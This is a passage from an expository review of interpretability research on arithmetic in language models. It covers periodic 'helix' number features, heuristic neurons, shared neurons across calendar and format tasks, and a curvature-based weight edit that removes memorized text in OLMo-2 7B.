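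Levy and Geva also changed digits inside the model. In problems such as "375 + 0 =", they moved one digit to the opposite side of its circle at layer 3. Moving the tens digit, for example, should change 375 to 325. The model gave the exact intended number in only 10% to 15% of cases, depending on the digit, though about half of its answers were close. Changing the number along a line succeeded in less than 1% of cases. The circles therefore affect the answer, but the intervention controls it poorly. Levy and Geva suggest that the model may have other representations of the number, or that some information leaves the operand's position before layer 3. The size of the change may also matter, since half a turn is the largest possible on a circle, and Du and colleagues found that changing a final 0 to 5 was much harder than changing it to 1.

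### Heuristics as waves

Many of the rules that Nikankin and colleagues assigned to neurons correspond to a wave with a certain period and peak. A neuron that follows such a wave and fires only near its peak would look like a heuristic neuron:

| Heuristic label | Matching wave |
|---|---|
| Result is even | Period 2, peak at 0 |
| Result ends in 8 | Period 10, peak at 8 |
| Result has 6 in the tens place | Period 100, peak between 64 and 65 |
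| Result lies between 150 and 180 | Period above 180, peak at 165 |
| Result is a multiple of 13 | Period 13, peak at 0 |

The range rule needs such a long period because a wave repeats. With period 100 and a peak at 165, a neuron would respond strongly to results from 150 to 180, but equally to results from 50 to 80 and from 250 to 280. Together, the other two ranges contain twice as many subtraction problems as the 150 to 180 range, so only about a third of the problems that activate the neuron most would satisfy the rule, unless the neuron's output is stronger for one of the three ranges. The matching procedure requires 60%. A period above 180 leaves only one range between 0 and 300. The neuron could also combine a shorter wave with the line that represents size.

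For 226 − 68, the range from 150 to 180 leaves 31 candidates. Of these, only 158, 168 and 178 have a remainder of 8 when divided by 10, and only 158 has a remainder of 8 when divided by 50. One could describe these constraints as three heuristics that overlap at 158, or as three periodic features of the same number.

Real waves do not eliminate candidates but give them higher or lower scores. Suppose a model uses the four periods of the helix with equal weight, and all four waves peak at 158:

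| Candidate | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 159 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 160 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 0.99 | 1.49 |
| 168 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 3.81 |
| 258 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

None of the four waves can separate 258 from 158, so the model would need other information about size to reject 258. Among nearby numbers, the hardest to distinguish from 158 are 148 and 168, rather than 157 and 159. GPT-J's errors match this pattern. In Kantamneni and Tegmark's experiments, its wrong numerical answers were 10 too low in 45.7% of cases and 10 too high in 27.9%. Forgotten carries do not seem to explain the answers that were 10 too low, since these were not significantly more common when the last digits added up to more than 10.

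The table also shows why a model would track parity even though period 10 already determines it. Without the period-2 wave, the lead of 158 over 159 shrinks from 2.88 to 0.88. Feucht and colleagues saw this effect in Llama-3.1-8B, where switching off just two parity neurons shifted probability from the right answer to its neighbours.

### One computation or a mixture

Nikankin and colleagues argue that periodic features give "only a partial view", because heuristic neurons also draw on many other features. Kantamneni and Tegmark instead treat many of the same neurons as parts of one computation that builds a helix that represents the sum and reads the answer from it.

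Much of the evidence fits both views. Striped activation plots could come from rules or waves. For example, the activation of the first-layer neuron in Llama3-8B that fires for numbers ending in 8 could be a wave with period 10 that peaks at 8. Periodic neurons would also pass the ablation tests, as the hypothetical ten-neuron network does. Errors of exactly 10 could come from a weak range heuristic or from a wave with period 100 that barely separates 158 from 168.

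Other findings favour a mixture. A neuron for multiples of 13 and a division neuron for the results 1, 2, 7 and 8 do not fit a helix with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. Both come from operators for which the helix works less well than PCA, so they are weak evidence against a periodic account of addition. The evidence from addition itself is mixed. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that a neuron whose input mainly follows one period often raises and lowers the logits of answers with that same period, as a shared computation would require. But each neuron's exact effect on the logits was too complicated for simple waves to describe. In the small networks of Yip and colleagues, one formula described both a neuron's input and its output.

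The parity neurons in Llama-3.1-8B show why the two views are hard to separate. One fires for an even number plus an odd number. The other fires for two even numbers but not for two odd ones, although both sums are even. The rule "both operands are even" therefore fits the second neuron's response better than a wave in the sum does. Yet that response has period 2 in each operand, and both neurons write to the feature for period 2.

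A better test would fit a wave formula and a heuristic label to each neuron on some operands, then compare how well they predict its activity on operands left out of the fit. Suppose a neuron fires for results from 150 to 180, and the fit used only results up to 200. The label predicts that the neuron stays silent above 200, while a wave with period 100 predicts that it fires again around 265. If the wave formulas predict the activity of most neurons better than the labels do, the neurons belong to a system that a few formulas describe. If the labels do as well or better, the formulas are only a convenient summary of some of the rules.

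The formula for GPT-J's neurons has 27 adjustable numbers, while a range label needs only two boundaries and perhaps two activity levels. A formula with more adjustable numbers will fit known data better even if it is wrong, so a fair comparison has to test both on unseen operands. Every problem containing those operands should be left out of the fitting, because a neuron's response to 36 + 59 is easy to guess from its response to 35 + 60.

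Kantamneni and Tegmark came close to this test. They tested the helix as a code for operands on held-out numbers, but they report no such check for the neuron formulas and did not compare the formulas with heuristic labels. Their results make it likely that a periodic computation performs much of the addition in GPT-J. The evidence is weaker for Llama3.1-8B, where the helix for the sum had less effect, and weaker still for multiplication and division.

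### Readable but not necessarily used

A strong wave in the number vectors does not guarantee that a probe can read the remainder. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), whose team includes all four GPT-2-XL authors, proves this with a simple construction. It places each number r + 10m, where r is the last digit, at position r + Bm on a line. If B is 0, all numbers that end in 8, and only those, share a point. If B is 1, then 8, 17 and 26 share a point, so position no longer determines the last digit. But the average positions for successive last digits are still one step apart, so the wave with period 10 is just as strong.

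This also happens in trained networks. Fu and colleagues trained a transformer and an LSTM, an older type of network that processes text one token at a time, on the same 10 billion tokens. The LSTM had the stronger wave with period 10, but a linear probe could not read the last digit from its number vectors better than chance. On the transformer's vectors, the probe scored 85 on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. Even a count of how often each number appears in the training text contains waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10. A spectrum alone therefore can't show that a model's waves carry readable remainders, but the larger pretrained models that the team examined passed the probing test almost perfectly, so theirs do.

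A feature that can be read from a model may still have no effect on its answer. Levy and Geva's digit probes recovered whole numbers 91% of the time, but changing the same directions gave the intended answer in at most 15% of cases. Feucht and colleagues could steer Llama-3.1-8B to a different sum by changing its periodic features, but only after making them ten times as large as normal. They think this suggests that these features alone may not override the rest of the computation. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix more strictly by inserting it at its fitted size, and recovered most of the normal effect.

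Most of these interventions involve addition of small numbers. Zhou and colleagues used operands up to 260, and Kantamneni and Tegmark stopped at 99. In GPT-J, the jump at 100 suggests that the model represents three-digit numbers differently, so the helix may not extend to them unchanged. Models that split numbers into digits also need extra steps to combine the digits, even if they represent each one on a circle. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) reports such circles in the deeper layers of a model that reads numbers one digit at a time. The tests of the helix did not cover 226 − 68, since 226 is above 99 and the only subtraction they included was taking away 23.

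## Reuse across tasks and formats

A model that has a general way to add should also use it for questions that are not written as sums. Feucht and colleagues tested this in Llama-3.1-8B with questions about months, weekdays and hours. To answer "what month is six months after August?", for example, the model computes 8 + 6 = 14. It also represents the twelve months on a circle at the position where the question names the month, so it could instead have moved six steps around that circle.

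The model's errors suggest that it adds the offset to the month's number, with January as 1. It correctly answered all the months questions with sums of at most 12, 68% of those with sums from 13 to 24, and 31% of those with larger sums. If it counted around a circle instead, November to March would be no harder than January to May, since both are four steps. Large sums tend to come with large offsets, which are probably rarer in ordinary text and may be harder for that reason, but even among offsets of up to twelve months, most errors came from questions that run past the end of the year.

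### Finding the sum

To see where the model combines the two numbers, the team used a method called distributed alignment search. It looks for a few directions in the residual stream that carry one piece of information, such as the starting month. The team ran the model on two questions and replaced only the part of the vector that lies along those directions:

$$h = h_o + R\,(R^\top h_c - R^\top h_o)$$

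Here h_o is the vector at the last token of the original question, h_c is the vector from the other question, and the columns of R are the chosen directions. The residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, and R covers at most 16 of them. Training adjusts R so that the swap changes the answer as intended. For example, moving the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should make the model answer December, two months after October. The team trained on 3,584 pairs of questions for each task and tested on 512 others, using only questions that the model answers correctly.

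Just before the MLP of layer 18, swapping either the starting point or the offset gave the intended answer in 93% to 99% of test pairs for months, weekdays and hours. Just after that MLP, success for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points. Swapping along the directions for the answer now worked instead, in 85% of cases for months, 98% for weekdays, 94% for hours and 97% for plain sums. The circle of months did not reliably appear at the last token until layers 22 to 25, so the model had combined the inputs several layers before it represented the answer as a month.

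With plain sums, however, the team could swap a single operand successfully in only 62% to 64% of cases, even before layer 18. Earlier layers may already have started to combine the operands, in which case layer 18 does only part of the addition.

### From August to an unrelated sum

The tasks could use the same layer without using the same mechanism. To test this, the team moved the model's representation of the answer from a months question into an unrelated sum. If the model represents an answer of February as 14, the sum should now come out as 14. At layer 18, this worked in more than 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high. The change never made the model more likely to output a month. The model also represented 3 and 15 differently, although both stand for March.

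The answers that were 100 too high support the idea that the model moved a periodic code. Feucht and colleagues found periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, so 14 and 114 occupy the same position on every circle, as do 158 and 258 in the earlier example. They suggest that the model never needs to represent the hundreds place for months, because those sums never exceed 36.

Moving the result of a plain sum into a months question also worked. With the value from 6 + 8 inserted, the model should answer February, whichever months question it was given. Such swaps produced the predicted answer at least 40% of the time in all three tasks, and for months they did so about as often as the model answers ordinary questions correctly. The team had fitted the directions for each task separately, so that training did not reward swaps between tasks.

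Weekdays fit the pattern less well. The results made sense only after the team numbered the days with Monday as 5, while steering worked best with Saturday as 0. The two numberings partly agree, since Monday as 5 makes Saturday 10, and 10 and 0 are the same point on circles with periods 2, 5 and 10. But the team chose both numberings after seeing results, and they say they do not understand how the model numbers the days.

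When the model gets a months question wrong, it has often added correctly and then failed to turn the total into a month. For "twenty months after October", it should add 10 and 20 to get 30, and then convert 30 to June. On questions of this kind that the model answered wrongly, moving the internal value into a plain sum revealed the correct total in 63% of interventions.

That conversion does not look like a general procedure. Llama-3.1-8B does poorly when asked directly for the remainder of a sum after division by 7, 12 or 24, even when the sums are in the same range as those in the calendar questions. This and the falling accuracy for larger totals would fit a model that learned the conversion piece by piece and learned the common cases best. Feucht and colleagues did not study how the conversion works, so this is only a plausible reading.

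### Steering with circles learned from sums

The next experiment tested whether the periodic features themselves affect the answers. Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes on plain sums to read the total's position on a circle, for every period from 1 to 150. The probes worked well for periods of 2, 5, 10 and 20. For longer periods, the signal was strong but spread over many neighbouring values. From these, the team chose 50 and 100, partly because they suit a base-10 system.

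They then used these probes to change the model's answers to calendar questions. "Four months after March" gives 7, or July. To make the model answer June, they moved the period-10 feature from 252° to 216°, the period-5 feature from 144° to 72°, and the features for the other periods in the same way. On average, the probability moved to the intended month. This is good evidence of reuse, because they had fitted the probes only to sums.

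However, the steering required features ten times their normal size. Results also varied by question. Steering worked well for "seven months after January" but mostly failed for "three months after January". *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a summary from Goodfire, the interpretability company where part of the team works, presents the steering as proof that the network computes with these circles. In a footnote, it mentions the unnatural magnitudes and calls the account "compelling, but incomplete", which is more accurate than calling it proof. The swaps between tasks are stronger evidence because they insert values that the model itself produced.

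### The 28 neurons

Feucht and colleagues then measured how much of the vector each neuron in layer 18 writes lies along the directions for the answer, and kept the neurons that scored above 0.4. This gave 28 neurons for plain sums, 26 for hours, 16 for months and 15 for weekdays. Except for one hours neuron, every neuron chosen for a calendar task was also among the 28 for plain sums. Random groups of 16 and 28 neurons from a layer of about 14,000 would usually have none in common.

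The team switched off these 28 neurons and, in a separate test, all the other neurons in the layer. They also reversed the sign of the 28 neurons' activations.

| Task | Intact model | Only the 28 left in layer 18 | The 28 set to zero | Signs of the 28 reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sums, operands 1 to 100 | 95% | 86% | 24% | 3% |
| Months, offsets 1 to 12 | 81% | 78% | 37% | 15% |
| Weekdays, offsets 1 to 7 | 92% | 90% | 41% | 20% |
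| Hours, offsets 1 to 24 | 93% | 81% | 51% | 16% |

Removing 0.2% of the layer does far more damage than removing the other 99.8%. The damage affects all four tasks, as one would expect if they share a core. Reversing the neurons' signs is worse than silencing them because it makes them point to the opposite side of each circle, which favours wrong answers.

The neurons fall into groups by period. As the total grows, each neuron's activation rises and falls with one of the six periods, and the neuron writes to the circle with the same period. The outputs of the neurons in a group add up to a vector that points to the total's remainder when divided by the period. For "four hours after 18:00", with a total of 22, the groups for periods 5, 10 and 20 point to 2, and the parity neurons indicate an even number. A short description therefore covers much of what the neurons do, which is hard to explain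 if they are unrelated rules. It covers less of how they read their inputs, since some neurons read the two numbers separately and others read both at once.

The two parity neurons described earlier write almost identical vectors (cosine similarity 0.997), but one neuron's activation is always negative. As a result, one pushes towards odd numbers and the other towards even numbers. Neither seems to respond when both operands are odd, so for 7 + 5 the model must rely on the absence of a push towards odd numbers or get the parity from elsewhere.

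The 28 neurons do not account for all of layer 18's contribution. When the team kept only these neurons in the layer, the model made new errors in plain sums, mostly when both operands were large. The team had set the threshold of 0.4 by eye, and it may have excluded neurons with long periods, which help to locate the total's rough size. When the question was worded as one about the arrival of a flight several hours from now, the rest of the layer mattered at least as much as the 28 neurons. The intact model got 39% of these questions right, compared with 23% without the 28 neurons and 20% with only those neurons left in the layer.

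All of this concerns addition in one model. The researchers say they cannot assume that other models have the same mechanism.

### Symbols, word problems and code

Naganna and colleagues examined reuse across formats, using the same equations, Python code and word problems as in their comparison of heuristic labels. For each operator and format, they ranked the neurons in the later layers of Llama-3-8B and two smaller Llama models by their effect on the answer at the last token, then compared the rankings.

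The overlap between the three formats was highest when each list contained the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer, and fell as the lists grew longer. With random rankings, overlap would rise steadily, since longer lists are more likely to include the same neurons. Naganna and colleagues conclude that a small core of neurons serves all three formats and that less important neurons are increasingly specific to one format.

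Measurement error could produce some of this decline. Neurons far down the list have tiny effects, which the team estimated from only 100 prompts, so the order of these neurons may be mostly noise. If so, two samples of prompts in the same format might also produce different lower ranks. Comparing such samples would show how much of the decline comes from the change of format.

The team also tested whether the neurons common to all three lists matter, leaving all attention heads and earlier layers intact. Keeping only these neurons in the late layers preserved nearly all of the correct answer's relative logit for addition and subtraction, once the lists had about 100 to 500 neurons per layer. The logit recovered more gradually for multiplication and division. Removing the common neurons quickly damaged performance, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect.

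The team also tested problems that the model solves in one format but not in another. For example, it might answer 226 − 68 correctly in Python but not as a bare equation. They copied the activations of the common neurons at the last token from the Python run into the equation run. With lists of about 50 neurons per layer, this corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction and 80% to 85% in multiplication. For division, copying from word problems corrected about 90%, while copying from code gave variable results. Copying random neurons corrected almost none of the failures.

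Naganna and colleagues take this as evidence that the model fails because a shared circuit is in the wrong state, rather than because it uses a different circuit for each format. But many of these neurons write the answer, so copying their activations from the successful run also copies the answer. The repair therefore shows that the same neurons can produce the right output in both formats, but not where the failed run went wrong. The error could be in the computation itself or in an earlier step that reads the operands.

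A bag of heuristics could pass this test too. A neuron that promotes results from 150 to 180 is just as useful after a word problem as after an equation, so the model could use the same heuristics for every format. The team's labels do suggest that the common neurons respond to narrow patterns. For addition in bare equations, the neurons received about 2,300 labels, of which 808 were for digit patterns in the result, 596 for its remainders and 387 for its ranges. Only 22 were for one exact result, far fewer than a table with a separate neuron for each answer would have produced.

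The neurons' labels vary more across formats than their importance does. Exact agreement between formats is low, at 30.6%, though randomly shuffled labels would give only about 3%. For addition, these agreement figures cover 594 of the 784 common neurons, because the others received no label. A neuron can therefore matter in every format even if no single short description fits it in all of them.

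### Getting the numbers to the last token

Different tasks can reuse the late neurons without sharing the whole circuit. In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) removed as much communication between tokens as they could while keeping Llama-3-8B's arithmetic intact, starting with three-number sums such as 42 + 20 + 15.

In the first 15 layers, they kept each token from receiving information about the particular numbers at other positions. They did this by replacing the token's vector with an average over many prompts that had the same token in that position but different numbers elsewhere. The average keeps what those prompts have in common, such as the fact that the task is addition. In the next two layers (15 and 16, counting from 0), the last token could receive information from all the others. After that, the rest of the calculation had to take place at the last token, with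 no further information from the others.

This stripped-down model still solved 99.5% of the three-number sums that the full model solves. The result also rules out one plausible method, adding the first two numbers at an early position and the third at the end. Only a few attention heads in the two open layers mattered, since the model still got 95.5% of the sums right with about 59 of the 64 removed.

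The same stripped-down model did well on some other wordings and failed almost completely on the rest. The table shows the share of the full model's correct answers that the stripped-down model kept.

| Format | Addition | Subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| Bare equation | 85.4% | 98.7% |
| "The sum of ... and ... is" and its subtraction version | 100% | 100% |
| Word problem about cookies | 0.5% | 2.0% |
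| Short Python program | 0.1% | 2.0% |

When information can move normally between tokens, the model gets more than 99% of the word problems and Python programs right. Mamidanna and colleagues suggest that these formats require extra components to understand language or code. For instance, the last line of the Python program refers to the variables a and b. The model may have to connect each variable to its value before the last token can use it, and the restrictions on the early layers would prevent that.

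This result can be reconciled with the study of equations, word problems and code because the two experiments interfered with different parts of the model. Naganna and colleagues tested the late MLP neurons without changing attention or the early layers, while Mamidanna and colleagues restricted attention and left the late MLP neurons alone. A model could process each format differently, bring the operands to the last token, and then use many of the same neurons to calculate.

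Other work supports this division. *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?* (2025) reports a similar order of steps for word problems solved without chain of thought (CoT), or written working. The choice of operation forms in layers 13 and 14, the operands arrive in layers 15 and 16, and the calculation begins around layer 18. The choice of operation can also be moved between problems with letters and problems with numbers. For models that handle both text and images, *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) finds that the parts that process the question and generate the answer are largely interchangeable between the two formats, but the parts that process the data are not.

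### Number words in thirteen models

Most of this evidence comes from Llama models. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (de Varda, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models from six families, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Each model received 2,000 additions and subtractions in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian number words. Median accuracy was 87.4% in digits, 36.4% in English, 17.9% in Spanish and 6.8% in Italian.

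For each format, the team selected the 1% of neurons with the largest estimated effect on the model's own answer, whether or not that answer was right. Overlap with the digit set, measured as it was between operators in Llama3-8B, averaged 0.145 for English, 0.078 for Spanish and 0.069 for Italian. So about 25%, 14% and 13% of the neurons in these sets were also in the digit set, compared with 1% for random sets.

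So most of the important neurons differ when the numbers are written as words. But the models mostly fail in these formats, and the sets of important neurons include some that contribute to wrong answers. If a model also has to write its answer in words, neurons that promote tokens such as "158" cannot help.

How much a model used the digit neurons also predicted which problems it would solve. In English, greater use of these neurons was associated with correct answers in 12 of the 13 models, with a median correlation of 0.38. Models were almost always wrong when they hardly used these neurons, and they still failed on many problems when they did use them, though less often. De Varda and colleagues confirmed the pattern by patching the neurons' actual activations instead of estimating their effects.

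One would expect this if the digit neurons do a necessary part of the calculation and other parts of the model handle each format. The correlation is modest, though, and the model's uncertainty about its next token predicted success at least as well. The researchers also stress that they identified which neurons the formats share, not what those neurons compute. A shared set of heuristics would give the same result as a shared adder.

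### Why the neuron counts differ

A core of 28 neurons seems incompatible with the 3,200 that Nikankin and colleagues needed for one operator, but the numbers answer different questions.

| Count | What it refers to | What the researchers left intact |
|---|---|---|
| 28 | Neurons in layer 18 that write to the directions for the sum | Every other layer and all attention heads |
| 50 to 100 per layer | The list length at which three formats overlap most | Everything, since this is a comparison of lists |
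| 784 | Addition neurons common to the three formats, across the late layers | All attention heads and earlier layers, in the tests of common neurons |
| 3,200 | The top 200 neurons in each of 16 layers, for one operator | The circuit's attention heads and earlier MLP layers |

The range of 50 to 100 is the length of each format's list, so fewer neurons than that are common to all three lists. If the 784 common addition neurons come from 16 layers, they average 49 per layer, about a quarter of the top 200, the list length that Naganna and colleagues kept for their later analyses.

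The 28 neurons have less to do than the 3,200. Feucht and colleagues removed everything else in layer 18 but left the model's other 31 MLP layers intact. Some of these prepare the operands, and later ones can turn the sum into a token or correct a poor result. Nikankin and colleagues removed most neurons from all 16 late layers at once, so the remaining neurons had to do almost all the work of those layers.

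Small losses in single layers can add up. Keeping only the 28 neurons reduced accuracy on plain sums from 94.6% to 86.4%, about 91% of its original level. If 16 layers each lost the same share independently, accuracy would fall to about 22%. Real losses need not be independent, but the example shows why a few dozen neurons per layer would not be enough throughout the network, even though 28 can be enough in one layer.

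Feucht and colleagues chose neurons by the direction in which they write, while Nikankin and colleagues chose them by how much patching them changes the answer. A neuron that promotes 158 directly could rank high in Nikankin and colleagues' selection and be missing from Feucht and colleagues'. The two groups also used different models, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3-8B, and different ranges of numbers. These differences make it unclear how many of the 28 neurons would be among the 200 that Nikankin and colleagues kept in that layer.

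### A core that cannot work alone

The swaps between sums and months are the best evidence for a shared core. If each task had its own rules, a value from "six months after August" would not become 14 in an unrelated sum. The 28 neurons also respond to totals across the whole tested range, so they are general across numbers as well as tasks. The neurons shared by equations, word problems and code are general only across tasks if their labels are right, because each would respond to a narrow set of numbers.

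But neither group can do arithmetic alone. The model also has to find the operands, which it does differently in different formats, and convert the sum into a number or a month. This conversion can fail even when the core computes the sum correctly, since the internal total was correct in 63% of the failed months questions. The parts that handle these other steps belong to the tail in the sense that they serve fewer tasks or formats, but that doesn't mean they are memorized. A part that reads Python variables could follow a general rule and still be useless for anything else.

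The evidence is also much stronger for addition than for subtraction. Naganna and colleagues found subtraction neurons that serve several formats, but they did not test whether these neurons share a periodic computation. Feucht and colleagues did not ask questions that count backwards, such as "what month is four months before July?", so it is unknown whether Llama-3.1-8B uses the 28 neurons for 226 − 68. Moving the internal value from a backward months question into a plain subtraction would directly test whether the two share a mechanism.

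## Removing the weights used for memorized text

If a model does arithmetic with a small shared core and many rarely used parts, removing the rarely used parts should show what the core can do alone. Merullo and colleagues at Goodfire ran a similar experiment in 2025, though mainly to stop a model from reciting its training text. They removed the parts of the weights that the model seldom uses on ordinary text. The edited model could no longer recite most of the passages it had memorized and did about as well as before on logic tests, but it lost between a quarter and a third of its accuracy on arithmetic.

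### Sharp for one passage, flat on average

A model's loss is the error that training reduces. To see how much the loss depends on some part of the weights, imagine shifting the weights slightly in one direction, where a direction specifies how much each weight changes relative to the others. By the end of training the loss has little slope left, so a shift of size ε raises it by about

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, c\, \varepsilon^2$$

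where c is the loss curvature in that direction. If c is 100, a shift of 0.1 raises the loss by 0.5. If c is 0.01, the same shift raises it by only 0.00005, so the model would work almost equally well with slightly different weights.

Curvature also depends on the text used to measure the loss. Earlier studies found high curvature for single memorized examples, because even a small change to the weights that store a passage can break the recitation. But each passage depends on different directions, so a direction that is sharply curved for one passage is nearly flat on average over many texts. If a direction has a curvature of 1,000 for one passage and zero for the other 99,999 texts in a sample, its average curvature is 0.01. A direction with a curvature of 1 for every text has an average of 1, a hundred times as much. Mechanisms used for many texts therefore depend on directions that stay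 curved on average.

Calculating these averages exactly would require an entry for every pair of weights. A weight matrix with 4,096 inputs and 11,008 outputs has about 45 million weights, and so about 2 quadrillion pairs. Merullo and colleagues used an approximation called K-FAC (Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature), which builds the large table from two much smaller ones:

$$F_W \approx G \otimes A, \qquad A = \mathbb{E}[aa^\top], \quad G = \mathbb{E}[gg^\top]$$

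The Fisher information matrix, F_W, measures the average curvature of the loss for the weight matrix W. The vector a is the input to W, and g is the gradient, which measures how a small change in each output of W affects the loss. A therefore shows which input patterns are common and strong, and G shows which output changes matter most to the loss. The symbol ⊗ means that every entry of G multiplies every entry of A. The averages were taken over about 20 million tokens of text from the model's training mixtures.

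K-FAC also divides the weight matrix into components. Each component connects one input pattern to one output pattern, and its curvature is the product of a value for the input and a value for the output. The team ranked the components by curvature, kept the top ones that together made up 60% of the total curvature, and set the rest to zero.

The edit can remove most of the components. For example, if two input patterns have the values 8 and 2, and two output patterns have the values 0.9 and 0.1, the four products are 7.2, 1.8, 0.8 and 0.2. The first exceeds 60% of the total of 10, so the edit would delete the other three.

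### The edited model

The team edited layers 23 to 25 of OLMo-2 7B, a 32-layer open model whose training text is public. In each layer, they changed the two MLP matrices that determine how strongly the neurons fire, but not the matrix that holds the neurons' output vectors. They tried various layers and thresholds on about 500 memorized passages, chose the most effective edit, and tested it on 500 others.

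The original model reproduced 99.9% of the test passages exactly, and the edited model reproduced 3.4%. For historical quotations, which were not used to choose the edit, the rate fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. The edit also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. Its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens it is choosing between, rose from 19.0 to 22.8.

Other abilities suffered to very different degrees:

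| Kind of task | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with a source text supplied (open-book) | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory (closed-book) | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic-heavy tasks | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

Even for the same kind of question, removing the weights lowered scores much more when the model had to answer from memory. On the trivia test TriviaQA, its score fell from 78.0% to 64.8% without the source text, but only from 76.0% to 72.0% when it could read the relevant Wikipedia page.

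The arithmetic tasks included two-digit additions and subtractions, which the model saw after five solved examples, and GSM8K, a set of school word problems. The GSM8K score fell from 67.5% to 44.7%. On MMLU-Pro, a collection of exam questions, the mathematics score fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, while the computer science score barely changed (26.1% before, 26.3% after). The chemistry score fell by about a quarter and the business score by about a fifth; both subjects also involve calculation. The psychology score rose by one point.

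In one word problem, the edited model went wrong only in the final addition. Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has 4 times as many, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The edited model wrote the same working as the original, including 4 × 20 = 80 and 2 × 80 = 160. It then set up the correct sum, 20 + 80 + 160, but answered 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues note that the two models' working is not always this similar, but the example suggests that an edit can damage a model's calculation without damaging its ability to plan the solution.

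Two tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tests, fell below the range for arithmetic. The model kept 63% of its score on counting objects and 40% on multistep arithmetic, where accuracy dropped from 29.2% to 11.6%. A moderate loss on each calculation could produce the drop in multistep arithmetic. If the model kept 74% of its accuracy on each of three calculations, it would get all three right about 41% as often as before.

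### How much the comparison shows

The percentages are not directly comparable across tasks, because guessing raises the score on some of them. The original model got 76.4% of true-or-false logic expressions right. If the edit had destroyed this ability, guessing would still have given about 50%, or 65% of the original score, which is almost what the arithmetic tasks kept. The score rose to 81.2% after the edit, so guessing does not explain why the model could still do this task.

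Near-chance scores may explain some of the other results for logic. On puzzles about three, five and seven shuffled objects, the original model scored 34.8%, 20.4% and 15.2%, about what guessing among the objects would give, so it had little skill to lose. The published example of improved logic is also weaker evidence than it looks. The edited model correctly evaluated "False or not (True) and False" as false, but it wrongly applied the final "and False" to everything before it. With that grouping, the answer is false whatever comes first, so the model's other mistake, in the first part, did not affect the answer.

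A comparison with BalancedSubnet suggests that the loss in arithmetic was not due to general damage, which any large edit might do to precise calculation. BalancedSubnet is an existing method that is given a list of passages to forget and learns which weights to switch off. It raised perplexity slightly more, to 23.6, and reduced recitation of the test passages to 6.0%, but scores fell only to 61.0% on GSM8K, 22.6% on MMLU-Pro mathematics and 27.2% on multistep arithmetic.

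Stopping recitation therefore does not have to damage arithmetic this much. But BalancedSubnet left 60% of the historical quotations intact and made the model repeat the word "measure" on many memorized passages. It may have disrupted particular passages without removing what stored them. The comparison shows that the curvature edit harms arithmetic in particular, but not whether stored sums are the reason.

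The model's internal activity supports the same conclusion. At the MLP input in layer 22, the least curved half of the directions responded 23% more strongly to memorized passages than to ordinary text, while the most curved tenth responded 26% more strongly to ordinary text. In the edited layers, responses to two-digit sums resembled those to memorized passages, and responses to the logic expressions resembled those to ordinary text. This explains why the edit affected arithmetic so much, but it does not show what the removed directions were doing.

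### Stored sums or precise calculation

Merullo and colleagues leave two explanations open. OLMo-2 7B may have memorized the sums themselves, or exact calculation may need directions that the model uses for few texts.

Memorizing two-digit sums is feasible, since there are only 8,100 ordered additions of numbers from 10 to 99. Arithmetic kept about 70% of its accuracy after the edit and recitation kept almost none, but this doesn't rule out memorized sums, because the edit also spared many stored facts. Accuracy on relations such as a country's largest city changed by only a few points, while accuracy on companies' chief executives fell by 78% of its original level. The team ordered these relations by a measure that tends to follow how often the facts appear in training text. If OLMo-2 stores sums the same way as facts, common sums could survive the edit and rare ones could disappear.

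The other explanation covers two very different mechanisms. The narrowly used directions could hold many separate heuristics, as Nikankin and colleagues propose, or a precise periodic computation like the one Kantamneni and Tegmark describe. Merullo and colleagues mention both possibilities and say they can only speculate about the reason. Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, a summary for general readers, compares the model's arithmetic to people's reliance on memorized multiplication tables. It also describes the flat directions as "memorized content and other rarely-used patterns", which more accurately describes what the edit removes. The edit selects for narrow use, which is only one of the three senses of "memorized".

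In some networks, removing flat directions exposes a general ability that memorization had hidden. Merullo and colleagues trained an image classifier with wrong labels on 10% of its images. After they removed flat directions, the classifier repeated the wrong label for 3.5% of those images, down from 81.6%, and gave the correct label for 66.5%, up from 10.5%. Its accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%.

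*Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks* (Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in small transformers that had to infer a linear rule from examples. With further training, these networks memorized the rules they were trained on and became worse at inferring new ones. Removing flat directions from one MLP layer recovered about half of the lost ability.

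The edit made OLMo-2 worse at arithmetic. If the directions that the edit kept had contained a complete general method, the model would have kept its accuracy. So either the model had no complete general method, or that method needed some of the directions that the edit removed.

### A rarely used adder

A general method could easily lie in those directions, because average curvature combines how much a direction matters for each text with how many texts it matters for. The earlier example had a direction with a curvature of 1,000 for one passage in a sample of 100,000 texts. Suppose the model also has an exact addition mechanism with a curvature of 10 for each of the 100 texts that contain a sum. Both have an average curvature of 0.01, so the edit would treat a mechanism that can add any pair of numbers the same as a direction that stores a single passage.

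Sums are probably rare in ordinary text. According to *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026), numbers are rarer than words in training text, and most are small integers, round numbers or common dates. The model needs addition for only some of these numbers.

K-FAC can make a rare mechanism look flatter than it is because it averages inputs and gradients separately. This approximation is accurate only if the two are statistically independent, which *Steering by Influence* (2026) notes is not the case in practice.

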